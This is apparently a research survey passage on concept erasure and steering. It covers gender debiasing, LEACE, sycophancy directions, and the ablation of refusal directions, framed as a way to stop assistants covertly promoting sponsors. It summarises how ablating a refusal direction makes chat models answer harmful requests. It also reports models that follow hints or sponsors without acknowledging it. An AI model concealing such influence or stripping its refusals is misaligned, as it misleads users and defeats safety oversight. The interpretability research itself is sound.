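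This could distort an ablation experiment. If the removed direction encoded tone rather than promotion, the remaining promotion would be flat and factual. The random forest could then miss more than half of it, and the experimenter would report a large drop in promotion. The ModernBERT detector is much less likely to make this mistake, but all the ads in its training data were passages that a model had added to a finished answer. It may miss an answer that recommends the wrong flight without such a passage, so the experimenter still has to check which product the model chose and whether another would have served the user better.

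## Gender in word embeddings and what erasing a concept guarantees

Years before today's chatbots existed, researchers tried to remove a concept from word embeddings by cancelling a direction. Word embeddings give each word one vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Unlike an activation, this vector is the same in every sentence.

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding that was trained on Google News articles and represents each word as 300 numbers. The arithmetic that finds "queen" from "king", "man" and "woman" also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The researchers wanted to remove such stereotypes but keep the fact that a queen is a woman.

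"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" takes ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracts one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences aren't parallel, but a single direction accounts for most of the variation in them, and the paper uses this as the gender direction. It then removes that direction from the vector of every word that isn't gendered by definition and rescales the vectors to length one. A second step adjusts pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word such as "babysit" is equally close to both.

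The edit seemed to work. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies stereotyped before the edit and 6% after. The embedding's completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect how close two neutral words are to each other. For example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because "receptionist" and "softball" are both associated with women. After the edit, "receptionist" moved down the list of occupations closest to "softball" and "infielder" moved up. But they had no independent measure of how much of this indirect bias there should be, so they couldn't say how much was left.

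### Gender in the neighbouring words

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that removing the gender direction from word embeddings leaves most of the gender bias in place. Removing one direction out of 300 hardly changes the distance between most pairs of words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

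They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embedding, leaving out words like "mother". A clustering algorithm then split the edited vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original gender leaning with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. In a second test, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It classified 88.9% correctly, compared with 98.3% before the edit.

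They also tested an embedding that Zhao and colleagues had trained from scratch to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users could delete. Clustering recovered gender with 85.6% accuracy, and the classifier did so with 96.5%.

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. The earlier work had defined bias as the component along the gender direction and then set that component to zero, so it was bound to succeed by its own definition. An experimenter who ablated a promotion direction and then measured promotion along the same direction would have the same problem.

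Part of the failure came from the choice of direction. The clustering algorithm assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the groups is flat and a linear classifier could have drawn it. The direction derived from ten hand-picked word pairs evidently left out a lot of gender information that linear methods could have found.

### Removing one direction after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar, Gonen, Goldberg and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hand-picked pairs with a search for gender directions. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, then removes the direction the classifier uses. It repeats both steps on the resulting vectors until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

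Removing learned directions worked much better than removing hand-picked ones. A linear classifier could tell male-leaning from female-leaning words with 54.4% accuracy after ten learned directions were removed, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions from hand-picked pairs. After 35 rounds of the learned method, accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, which is no better than chance.

But a small neural network trained on the same edited vectors recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected this, since they designed the method to defeat only linear classifiers. More surprisingly, the type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance. Had Ravfogel and colleagues tested only that type, they might have concluded that the information was gone, so one classifier's failure to find a property is weak evidence that the property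 is absent.

Removing thirty-five directions was also unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only one, the difference between the two class averages. This protected against linear classifiers about as well and changed the vectors less.

### Testing whether a model uses the property

Erasing a property is also a way to test whether a model relies on it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, an early Google language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They used iterative nullspace projection to erase a grammatical property from the activations just before the model's word-prediction step, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. Without erasure, BERT was right about 94% of the time.

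| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions erased | Correct words after erasing the property | Correct words after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe was 85% accurate at identifying whether a word started a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in an earlier layer. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much the model depended on the property.

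Some of these results are hard to interpret because the method erased so many directions. It removed 738 directions to erase the grammatical relations between words, and removing 738 random directions also reduced BERT's accuracy to 12%. Researchers needed a method that removed fewer directions before they could attribute such damage to the loss of the property itself.

### The LEACE theorem

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when a linear classifier has nothing to go on. Let X be an activation and Z its label, for instance "promotes" or "does not promote". A linear predictor computes b + WX, where b is a constant and W a set of weights. A constant predictor ignores the activation and outputs b every time. The theorem states that

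lowest average loss with b + WX = lowest average loss with b alone

for every convex loss exactly when

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i.

A linear classifier can beat a constant guess only if the classes differ in their average activation, and whenever they differ, some linear classifier can. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. The log loss normally used to train classifiers is convex.

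If every class has the same average activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant prediction. Because the loss is convex, replacing every prediction with the average prediction for its class can't increase the average loss. Because the predictor is linear, the average prediction for a class is the same as the prediction for its average activation. The classes share an average activation, so after the replacement they all receive the same prediction.

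Equal averages are also necessary, because a linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under log loss if the two classes have different averages, μ₁ and μ₀. Adding a tiny weight vector w to the constant guess changes the loss by about −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)·w, where p is the share of examples in the class with average μ₁. This change is negative when w points from μ₀ to μ₁.

For a label with two values, ablating the difference-in-means direction satisfies the condition. In the three-number example, this changes the average with promotion from (3, 4, 1) to (0, 0, 1), which is also the average without promotion. A label with more values can need more directions ablated, up to one fewer than the number of values. For example, erasing a label that records which of five sponsors the model favours could take four directions.

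Plain ablation satisfies the theorem, but it can change the activations more than necessary. LEACE, the method that gave the paper its name, makes the smallest possible edit:

x′ = x − S⁻¹PS(x − m)

Here m is the average activation, S rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and S⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. (If the activations don't vary in some directions, a generalised inverse replaces S⁻¹.) Because the formula subtracts m first, the average activation doesn't change, whereas plain ablation can move it to an unusual value.

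Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference between ablation and LEACE with activations of two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 at random, and the second is the first plus the label, which is also 1 or −1. Suppose the first number represents the price of a flight and the label represents favouritism. Ablation sets the second number to zero, which erases the favouritism but also one of the two records of the price. LEACE replaces the second number with a copy of the first, which erases the favouritism and keeps the price. The mean squared change is 2 for ablation and 1 for LEACE.

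When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17. The older method had its largest effect when applied at layer 6, and LEACE at layer 11. An experimenter relying on the older method would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion about where BERT uses part-of-speech information.

### Equal averages and nonlinear rules

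The theorem is about average loss, so it doesn't rule out a linear classifier with high accuracy. Suppose nine of ten promoting activations have the value 1 and the tenth has −9, while ten non-promoting activations are all 0. Both groups average 0, yet the rule "promotion if the value exceeds 0.5" classifies 19 of the 20 correctly. A linear predictor can't achieve a lower log loss than a constant here because the penalty for the one extreme case is so large, but that case lowers accuracy by only one mistake. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks examples of one class above examples of the other. In this example, AUROC would be 0.9, where 0.5 is chance.

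Nonlinear rules are a more serious limitation. Consider the two airlines, A and B, that take turns as the sponsor. Let the first number in an activation be 1 if A is the sponsor and −1 if B is. Let the second be 1 if the model is about to recommend A and −1 if it is about to recommend B, and let the third be 1 if the model is favouring the sponsor and 0 otherwise.

| Sponsor | Recommendation | Activation | After ablating the third number |
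|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| B | B | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, −1, 0) |
| A | B | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| B | A | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |

The average is (0, 0, 1) for the two promoting rows and (0, 0, 0) for the others, so the difference-in-means vector is (0, 0, 1). Ablating it makes both averages (0, 0, 0), so the theorem applies. But the rule "promotion if the first two numbers have the same sign" still classifies all four cases correctly.

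A later layer could apply a rule like this. The MLP in each layer contains many units that compute a weighted sum and, in the simplest design, output zero if the sum is negative. Two such units are enough here:

½ max(0, x₁ + x₂) + ½ max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

This equals 1 in the promoting rows and 0 in the others. If the layer adds the result to the third number, it restores the original activations exactly. Ablating the direction at every layer would prevent that, but the layer could still write the result along another direction.

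The example shows that rebuilding is possible, but Belrose and colleagues did not measure whether trained models do it. Because an edit at one layer changes the activations in all later layers, computing every edit from the unedited model and applying them together may leave some of the concept in place. They therefore edited the first layer, ran the model to get new activations for the second, computed the edit for that layer, and continued this way through the last layer.

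They used this procedure to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models. In LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. An older erasure method, which satisfies the same theorem but makes larger edits, raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token by its frequency alone. If ablating a promotion direction damaged a model this badly, the experimenter should try a smaller edit before concluding that promotion and general ability are inseparable.

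### Erasing nonlinear information

Several recent methods try to protect a property from nonlinear classifiers as well. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measure the dependence between the property and the representation by searching a broad family of nonlinear functions for a pair, one applied to each, whose outputs are correlated. If no such pair exists, the property and the representation are statistically independent. Their method trains a series of small networks that gradually reduce this dependence while keeping the information needed for some task, such as predicting a person's profession from a biography. They report that it hides gender from nonlinear classifiers that could still recover some of it after earlier methods, and that it loses less useful information with more capable language models.

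*Obliviator*'s protection rests partly on experiments, so it may not hold against untested classifiers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a general choice between linear methods, whose proofs cover only part of the problem, and nonlinear methods, which work better but lack proofs. It proposes a nonlinear method with guarantees, but they hold only under certain conditions on the whole population of data. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that no method can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation, unless the experimenter knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the property in encrypted form.

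For promotion, a better goal than complete nonlinear erasure is probably to stop a sponsorship from influencing the recommendation. Whether an edit does that depends on what information the later layers use. In the airline example, anyone who knows the sponsor and the recommendation can work out whether the model favoured the sponsor. An edit that hid this from every possible classifier would have to destroy some of the information about the sponsor or the recommendation. But a good assistant may need both, for instance to tell the user truthfully that the flight it recommends is from a sponsor.

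### What the theorem means for a promotion direction

If an experimenter computes a difference-in-means vector from sponsored and unsponsored flight recommendations and ablates it, a linear probe trained with log loss can no longer beat a constant guess about whether the model is favouring the sponsor. This guarantee applies at the edited layer, to the activations used to compute the means.

This would be true of any label with two values, including whether the user's message contains an even number of letters, because it follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on how the model works. So if a linear probe for promotion fails after the ablation, that shows the experimenter did the subtraction correctly, but not that the model has stopped promoting. Evidence that it has stopped has to come from which flights it recommends. Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on much narrower concepts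 than part of speech, judged by the model's behaviour, and promotion would be a good candidate.

The guarantee also depends on the data, so it may not extend to payday lenders if the direction was computed from flights. Pooling several products doesn't fully solve this. Suppose that along some direction, promoting activations average 1 for flights and −1 for shoes, while non-promoting activations average −1 for flights and 1 for shoes. With equal numbers of each, both pooled averages are zero, so the difference-in-means vector has no component along this direction. But a probe trained only on flights could still use it to detect promotion. Ravfogel and colleagues point out the same problem with gender, which can be undetectable across a whole set of biographies but detectable among the nurses, so they trained each classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*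 also distinguishes between protecting a property across all the data and protecting it within each group. For promotion, the experimenter could compute a separate difference for each product category and ablate all of them, though this would be a larger edit.

Further training can also undo some of the benefit of erasure. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Before erasure, the classifier's rate of recognising the right profession differed between men and women by 0.198, on a measure that combines all the professions. Erasure reduced this gap to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the same edited representations raised its accuracy slightly, from 77.3% to 78.1%, but widened the gap again to 0.158. If a company fine-tunes a model after ablating a promotion direction, the later layers may similarly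 learn to use any remaining information about sponsors, so the company would need to test for promotion again.

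## Answers pulled by a cue in the prompt

A sponsorship instruction changes what a model recommends without changing any fact about the products. Similarly, if a user adds "I think the answer is C" to an exam question and C is wrong, a model that would otherwise have answered correctly often chooses C. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Several teams have computed directions for cues like this one and subtracted them from a model's activations. Their results are the best available guide to what a sponsorship direction might do.

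### Seven cues in five model families

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven misleading cues from an existing benchmark. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer. In another, the prompt contains a made-up earlier reply in which the model appears to have given that answer. Two more put an irrelevant fact or a bad argument before the question, and the remaining three use example questions with wrong answers or a misleading pattern.

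They tested versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each question with and without the cue, and the model had to answer with a single letter. A pair counted as flipped if the model was right without the cue but chose the cue's letter with it, and as resisted if the model was right both times. They left out questions that the model got wrong without the cue, since a wrong answer to those questions isn't evidence of the cue's influence.

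The direction was the difference between the mean activations on flipped and resisted prompts at the last token before the answer. All of these prompts contain the cue, so the direction can't simply represent the cue's presence.

For six of the cues, the questions came from four datasets, including general-knowledge exams and logic puzzles. Gupta and colleagues computed each direction from three datasets and tested it on the fourth, holding out each dataset in turn. Across five models, this gave 116 tests out of a possible 120. The missing four were for OLMo with the made-up earlier reply, which it went along with about 99% of the time, leaving too few resisted prompts to compare.

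They scored each test by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped prompt lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen resisted one (0.5 is chance). The direction beat random directions in all 116 tests, and each model's average AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.82. The user's suggestion was among the easiest cues to detect, at 0.76 to 0.88. In every model, the signal peaked between 55% and 74% of the way through the layers.

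If the cues favoured some letters over others, the direction might represent a letter, such as "answer C". Balancing the letters changed the average AUROC by at most 0.041 in any model.

The direction might also partly represent doubt, since a model that is barely sure of the right answer probably gives in to the cue more easily. This possibility is harder to exclude. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the questions alone, without the cue, predicted which answers would flip, and found AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.54. However, they used base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, and an assistant may represent its own doubt more clearly. In the flight task, the equivalent mistake would be to find a direction that represents "these two flights are about equally good" rather than promotion.

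Except for Qwen's, the base models also rarely followed the cues. Llama's base model flipped on 11 questions, compared with about 5,950 for the assistant version. Qwen's base model flipped more often than its assistant version. For OLMo, whose developers published intermediate versions, the flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% in the first stage of assistant training. If sponsor-following also comes from learning to use whatever the prompt says, it may be hard to separate from ordinary helpfulness.

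### How many answers came back

Gupta and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of the direction from the last token's activations at every layer. For each model, they chose the multiple that corrected the most flipped answers while keeping at least 90% of the resisted ones correct.

| Model | Mean AUROC | Flipped answers corrected | Resisted answers still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.82 | 20.1% | 94.8% |
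| OLMo | 0.76 | 15.7% | 92.8% |
| Gemma | 0.78 | 14.6% | 97.7% |
| Mistral | 0.69 | 13.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama | 0.74 | 7.4% | 96.4% |

A random direction corrected less than 5% of the flipped answers in every model, so the effect is real, but it is small. Even in Qwen, four out of five stayed wrong, although the direction predicted fairly well which prompts would flip the answer.

Stronger steering corrected more answers. At five times the strength in the table, Llama recovered 29.2% of flipped answers, but it presumably fell below the 90% limit, since the researchers didn't choose that strength. When the prompt had no cue, the subtraction lowered accuracy on questions that the models had originally answered correctly to between 94% and 98%, compared with 99% for a random direction.

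Subtracting the direction lowered the rate of choosing the cue's letter by up to 42 percentage points, while adding it raised that rate by at most 7. Some answers may therefore have moved away from the cue's letter without returning to the right one. These experiments did not use directional ablation, which sets the component along the direction to zero, so we don't know how many answers it would have corrected.

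### Do the cues share a direction?

How similar the cues' directions are depends on the model. In Qwen, the directions for four of the cues had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.85 with each other. In Llama, only one of the six pairs among the same four cues exceeded 0.10. The similarity between the directions for the user's suggestion and the made-up earlier reply ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma, even though the two cues seem to apply much the same kind of pressure.

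One cue's direction also partly worked against another cue. In Llama, a direction from a different cue corrected 21.9% of flipped answers on average, compared with 29.2% for the cue's own direction and 0.8% for a random one. In Qwen, the figures were 13.3%, 18.5% and 4.4%. The result for Llama is surprising because most of its directions overlap so little. Perhaps the small overlap accounts for most of the effect, or perhaps these directions help the model answer correctly for some reason unrelated to the particular cue.

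Sponsorship can also reach a model in different forms, such as an instruction in the system prompt or a flattering product description in the search results. In a model like Llama, these two forms could have nearly perpendicular directions. An experimenter could try an existing sycophancy vector on sponsored flights, but a vector computed from sponsored flights would probably work better.

### When a random direction works as well

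*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported larger reductions in two much bigger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. It grouped biases into four families: errors of judgement (such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate), sensitivity to how information is presented, social stereotypes, and response habits such as picking the first option. At the best settings, subtracting a direction reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%.

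Huang and colleagues' control experiments make it doubtful that the learned directions themselves were responsible for the drop in the bias score. At a strength of 1.5, the learned directions lowered the score by 0.120 on average across the eight combinations of model and family, and random directions lowered it by 0.113. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. Directions from one family also worked about as well on the other families. Huang and colleagues accept that any sufficiently large disturbance lowers the score. They still argue from the small average advantage that the learned directions capture something about bias, but this seems too generous given that random directions did slightly better in three of the eight combinations.

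A disturbance can reduce bias by breaking the model. In preliminary tests, Huang and colleagues found settings that reduced the bias score to zero. But a disturbance strength of 0.5 already cut accuracy on ten very easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, from 100% to 6.7%. At 1.0, the models got none right.

The main results on general ability are also less encouraging than they look, because Huang and colleagues ran those tests at a strength of 0.1, where the bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. Llama lost less than one percentage point on average across 25 benchmarks at that strength, but the larger reductions in its bias score needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. Qwen lost 19.0 points on average with the judgement vector at 2.2, and 50.5 points on a set of medical exam questions. The best trade-off was in Qwen with the vectors for stereotypes and response habits, which lowered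 the bias score by about 0.15 with a loss of around one point or less in general ability. But the comparison with random directions used a strength fifteen times higher, so it doesn't show whether a random vector would have done the same.

The way Huang and colleagues found the directions may explain part of the problem. In their first attempt, only one of the two sets of prompts contained a warning against bias, and probes could tell the sets apart almost perfectly even at the first layer. The researchers recognised that the probes were detecting the warning. In the second attempt, both sets mentioned the same mental shortcut, but one recommended relying on it and the other advised against it. Probes still averaged 97.8% accuracy, which the researchers took as evidence that the models represent the biases themselves.

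That conclusion doesn't follow, because the wording still differed and the labels recorded which prompt the model had read, not whether its answer was biased. For judgement biases, accuracy averaged 99.8% across the 80 layers, so it must have been above 80% even at the first layer. By the researchers' own reasoning, high accuracy so early suggests that a probe is detecting surface wording. Comparing the prompts "favour our partners" and "do not favour our partners" could lead to the same mistake.

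*CogBias* also reports that its directions are nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.01. This figure compares Llama's direction for each family with Qwen's, so it doesn't show whether the four families have separate directions within one model. A value this small is expected, because nothing makes two separately trained models use the same coordinates, and unrelated directions in a space with 8,192 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.01 in magnitude. A promotion vector computed for Llama would therefore be useless in Qwen.

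### Detecting that a hint changed the answer

A direction too weak to correct a model's answers might still show when a cue has influenced them. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is…" to exam questions, always naming a wrong answer. They labelled the model as influenced if the hint raised the probability of that answer by more than a set threshold. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activations at the last token of the hint, before the model had written anything. Across this task and two others, their probes reached 83 to 91% accuracy on new examples.

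According to the probe, the hint influenced Llama and Gemma in nearly 40% of cases. Llama's written reasoning acknowledged it in only 29% of those cases, and Gemma's in only 23%. Models that recommend sponsored flights also often fail to mention the sponsorship, so a probe might be able to flag answers that need a disclosure.

Hong and colleagues trained the models to make their written reasoning agree with the probe, which improved the agreement, but they did not subtract the probe's direction. When they removed the hint to see how often the answer changed, the rate was about the same before and after training (59.5% and 62.7% among the cases that had improved). The models had become more accurate about whether they relied on hints, but they relied on them about as much. The same training applied to sponsorship might make a model more open about promoting a product without making it promote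 the product less.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) distinguishes cases where a model gives the hinted answer because of the hint from cases where it would have given that answer anyway. This distinction matters for such a detector because a recommendation for a sponsor's shoes is not promotion if the model would have chosen them without the instruction. The experimenter can run every request with and without a sponsor and count a recommendation as flipped only if the sponsor changed it.

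### Recommendations have no answer key

That comparison also helps with the most obvious difference between exams and shopping, which is that a recommendation often has no correct answer. *BASIL* (2025) points out that lost accuracy can't measure sycophancy on subjective questions, and that changing an answer may be reasonable because a user's opinion can be real evidence. A sponsorship is a cleaner cue, because an airline's commission payments are almost no evidence of whether its flight suits the user. But the sponsorship comes as an instruction from the company that runs the assistant, which models are trained to follow, while only the user's suggestion among the seven cues is anything like an instruction.

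In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on questions of taste, such as telling it that cats are better than dogs and, in a separate conversation, that dogs are better than cats. If the model usually agreed with both claims, he classified the topic as sycophantic. He then steered the model with a vector computed from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing answers. Agreement on sycophantic topics fell by 89%, far more than Gupta and colleagues found. This may be because the model did not consistently favor either animal to begin with.

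The vector also reduced agreement with true statements, such as "the Earth is round", by 14%. The activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in largely different subspaces, but the vector overlapped equally with both. A promotion vector could also weaken sincere recommendations. Trials in which the sponsored flight is plainly better would reveal whether it does.

A more selective vector may be possible. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) report in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that they found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others. If sponsored and sincere recommendations were equally separable, an experimenter would need contrast pairs that include both to tell them apart, since Buchan's agree-or-disagree comparison mixed sycophantic and genuine agreement.

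### From one letter to a long answer

The difference in length is a bigger problem for the analogy. A single-letter answer involves one choice at one token, whereas a model writing a long reply can promote a product by describing it first, giving it an extra sentence or leaving out its worst review. Lin and colleagues treat an advertisement as a short span within a much longer response, but favouritism can also be spread thinly across the whole response.

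The evidence on longer answers is discouraging. When Gupta and colleagues let the models reason in writing before answering, in a pilot experiment, the direction they found was much weaker and nearly perpendicular to the one for single-letter answers. In *CogBias*, probes for response habits were almost perfect at the end of the prompt, but while the model was writing its reply, their AUROC was 0.52 in Llama, barely better than chance, and 0.86 in Qwen.

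Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction in ordinary written answers. They asked two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trivia questions and then objected to the answers, for example with "Are you sure?". The models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 42 to 43% of cases. In a pilot with 52 examples, a difference-in-means vector seemed to distinguish giving in from holding firm, with an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to compute it. On held-out questions, the AUROC was 0.53. With more data, the best AUROCs on held-out questions were 0.58 and 0.55, while the same procedure detected whether there had been an objection with an AUROC of 1.

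These models are much smaller than the ones Gupta and colleagues used, which may fully explain the difference in results. But Aamir and Bin Adil also compared giving in and holding firm on the same question, so their vector couldn't pick up differences in difficulty between questions. If that explains the weaker result, part of the signal Gupta and colleagues found came from the questions. Either way, an experimenter with fifty sponsored answers and thousands of activations per token can expect to find a direction that looks impressive, even if the model has no single direction for promotion.

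The last token's residual stream may also be the wrong place to intervene. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering attention heads, the separate units within each attention step, was more effective for sycophancy than steering the residual stream. A sponsorship instruction sits in the system prompt, often far from the recommendation, so some heads must carry its influence forward. Steering those heads might stop the influence before it spreads through the reply.

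### What to expect from a sponsorship direction

Nobody has measured this for sponsors, so these estimates are inferences from the experiments on other cues. In a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters that answers with only the name of an airline, a sponsorship direction could probably be used on a new type of product to predict which prompts end in a sponsored recommendation, with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8. The direction would probably be clearest a little past the middle of the network. Subtracting it weakly enough to preserve most good answers would reverse perhaps 7 to 20% of the recommendations that the sponsorship had changed.

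If the model recommends the sponsor half the time and would never do so without the cue, subtraction would lower the rate from 50% to between 40% and 46.5%. Maier and colleagues eliminated over 90% of sponsored recommendations with a line asking the model to disregard sponsorship. The estimate for subtraction could be too low, because the flight task has only two options and any answer that doesn't choose the sponsor must choose the other flight. Buchan's results also suggest that the model would be easier to steer if it only weakly preferred one flight. The effect would more likely be smaller in long answers, where a direction found from one-word answers might not work at all.

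An effect of this size is easy to miss. An experimenter needs almost 400 trials with the vector and almost 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 46.5% with the same probability requires about 3,200 trials with the vector and 3,200 without it.

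## Whether refusal has one direction or several

Subtracting a cue's direction corrected at most a fifth of the answers the cue had changed, at strengths that left most good answers intact. Researchers have had much stronger results with refusal, in which a chat model declines certain requests. Several teams have since examined whether a single direction accounts for refusal.

### The original result

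In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. By the usual tests, this direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal, since ablating it made the models answer requests they would normally refuse and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, a small Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

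In the Llama-2 family, ablation had much less effect when the developer's default system prompt was present, and the wording of that prompt didn't fully explain why. In the Qwen family, the prompt made little difference. Sponsorship instructions normally sit in the system prompt, so ablating a promotion direction may work with one system prompt but fail with another.

What the direction represents is also unclear. It was found by comparing harmful and harmless requests, so it could stand for "this request is harmful" as well as "decline this request". According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that these are separate directions. A model tricked into answering a harmful request may still represent it as harmful. If promotion works similarly, a model could stop favouring a sponsor but still represent which airline is the sponsor, as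 it would need to in order to disclose the sponsorship.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that two standard methods gave different "refusal directions" for how Qwen3-1.7B declines questions it can't answer. The direction from a trained probe was mostly associated with the words that open a refusal. The difference in means also captured the question's topic and how current that topic was. With promotion, a probe might similarly find a direction for phrases like "I'd recommend", while the difference in means also picks up the type of product, such as running shoes.

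### Cones of directions

More than one direction can pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency. Suppose a model has two activations per token and promotes a product whenever their sum exceeds 3. A question about shoes produces the activations (2, 2). Ablating the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 2), whose sum is 2, so the promotion stops. Ablating (0, 1) also stops it, and so does ablating (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.32, −0.24). Adding four units of any of these three directions to (0, 0) makes the model promote a product.

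All the directions between (1, 0) and (0, 1) behave this way, and together they form a two-dimensional cone. In general, a cone consists of every vector

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular directions and none of the λ's is negative. The restriction matters because a negative coefficient can work against the behaviour. In the example, (0.8, −0.6) lies outside the cone, and ablating it leaves (1.68, 2.24), so the model continues to promote.

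Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for such cones in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They searched for directions by optimisation rather than by averaging activations. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to stop refusals without changing the answers to harmless requests.

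They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Directions sampled from the larger cones had weaker and less reliable effects, especially in the smaller Qwen models. The largest Qwen model has 5,120 activations per token and the smallest has 1,536, which may explain why the larger model has room for more refusal directions.

A cone doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms, though. The two-number model has only one mechanism, which depends on the sum of the activations and therefore on the single direction (0.71, 0.71). The cone is the set of directions close enough to that direction. This explanation becomes less convincing as the number of dimensions grows. If five perpendicular directions contributed equally to such a sum, ablating one would reduce it by a fifth, which would stop the behaviour only if the sum was barely above the threshold.

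The optimised directions also had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the scores of seven models by an average of 5.6 points, while ablating an optimised direction lowered them by 3.1. Some of the damage therefore came from the choice of direction rather than the loss of refusal. If removing a promotion vector harms general ability, an experimenter could try the same kind of search while requiring that answers to requests without a sponsor stay the same.

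### Perpendicular directions can still interact

To find out whether refusal has more than one mechanism, Wollschläger and colleagues needed a stricter test than perpendicularity. If r and v are perpendicular, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged:

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x

But this holds only where the edit takes place. Later layers compute new values from the altered activation, and those values may differ along r. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, but ablating either direction made activations in later layers point less strongly along the other.

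They therefore defined two directions as representationally independent if ablating one doesn't change how strongly the activations point along the other at any layer. For each model, they found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each weakened refusal more than a random direction did, but the effect shrank with each direction they added to the set.

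In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several independent directions together weakened refusal more than ablating one. Combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers didn't have this effect, presumably because those vectors are versions of the same direction. This contrast is the best evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that changing a prompt's text could reduce the activation along one of the independent directions, so that direction isn't confined to activations that no text can produce.

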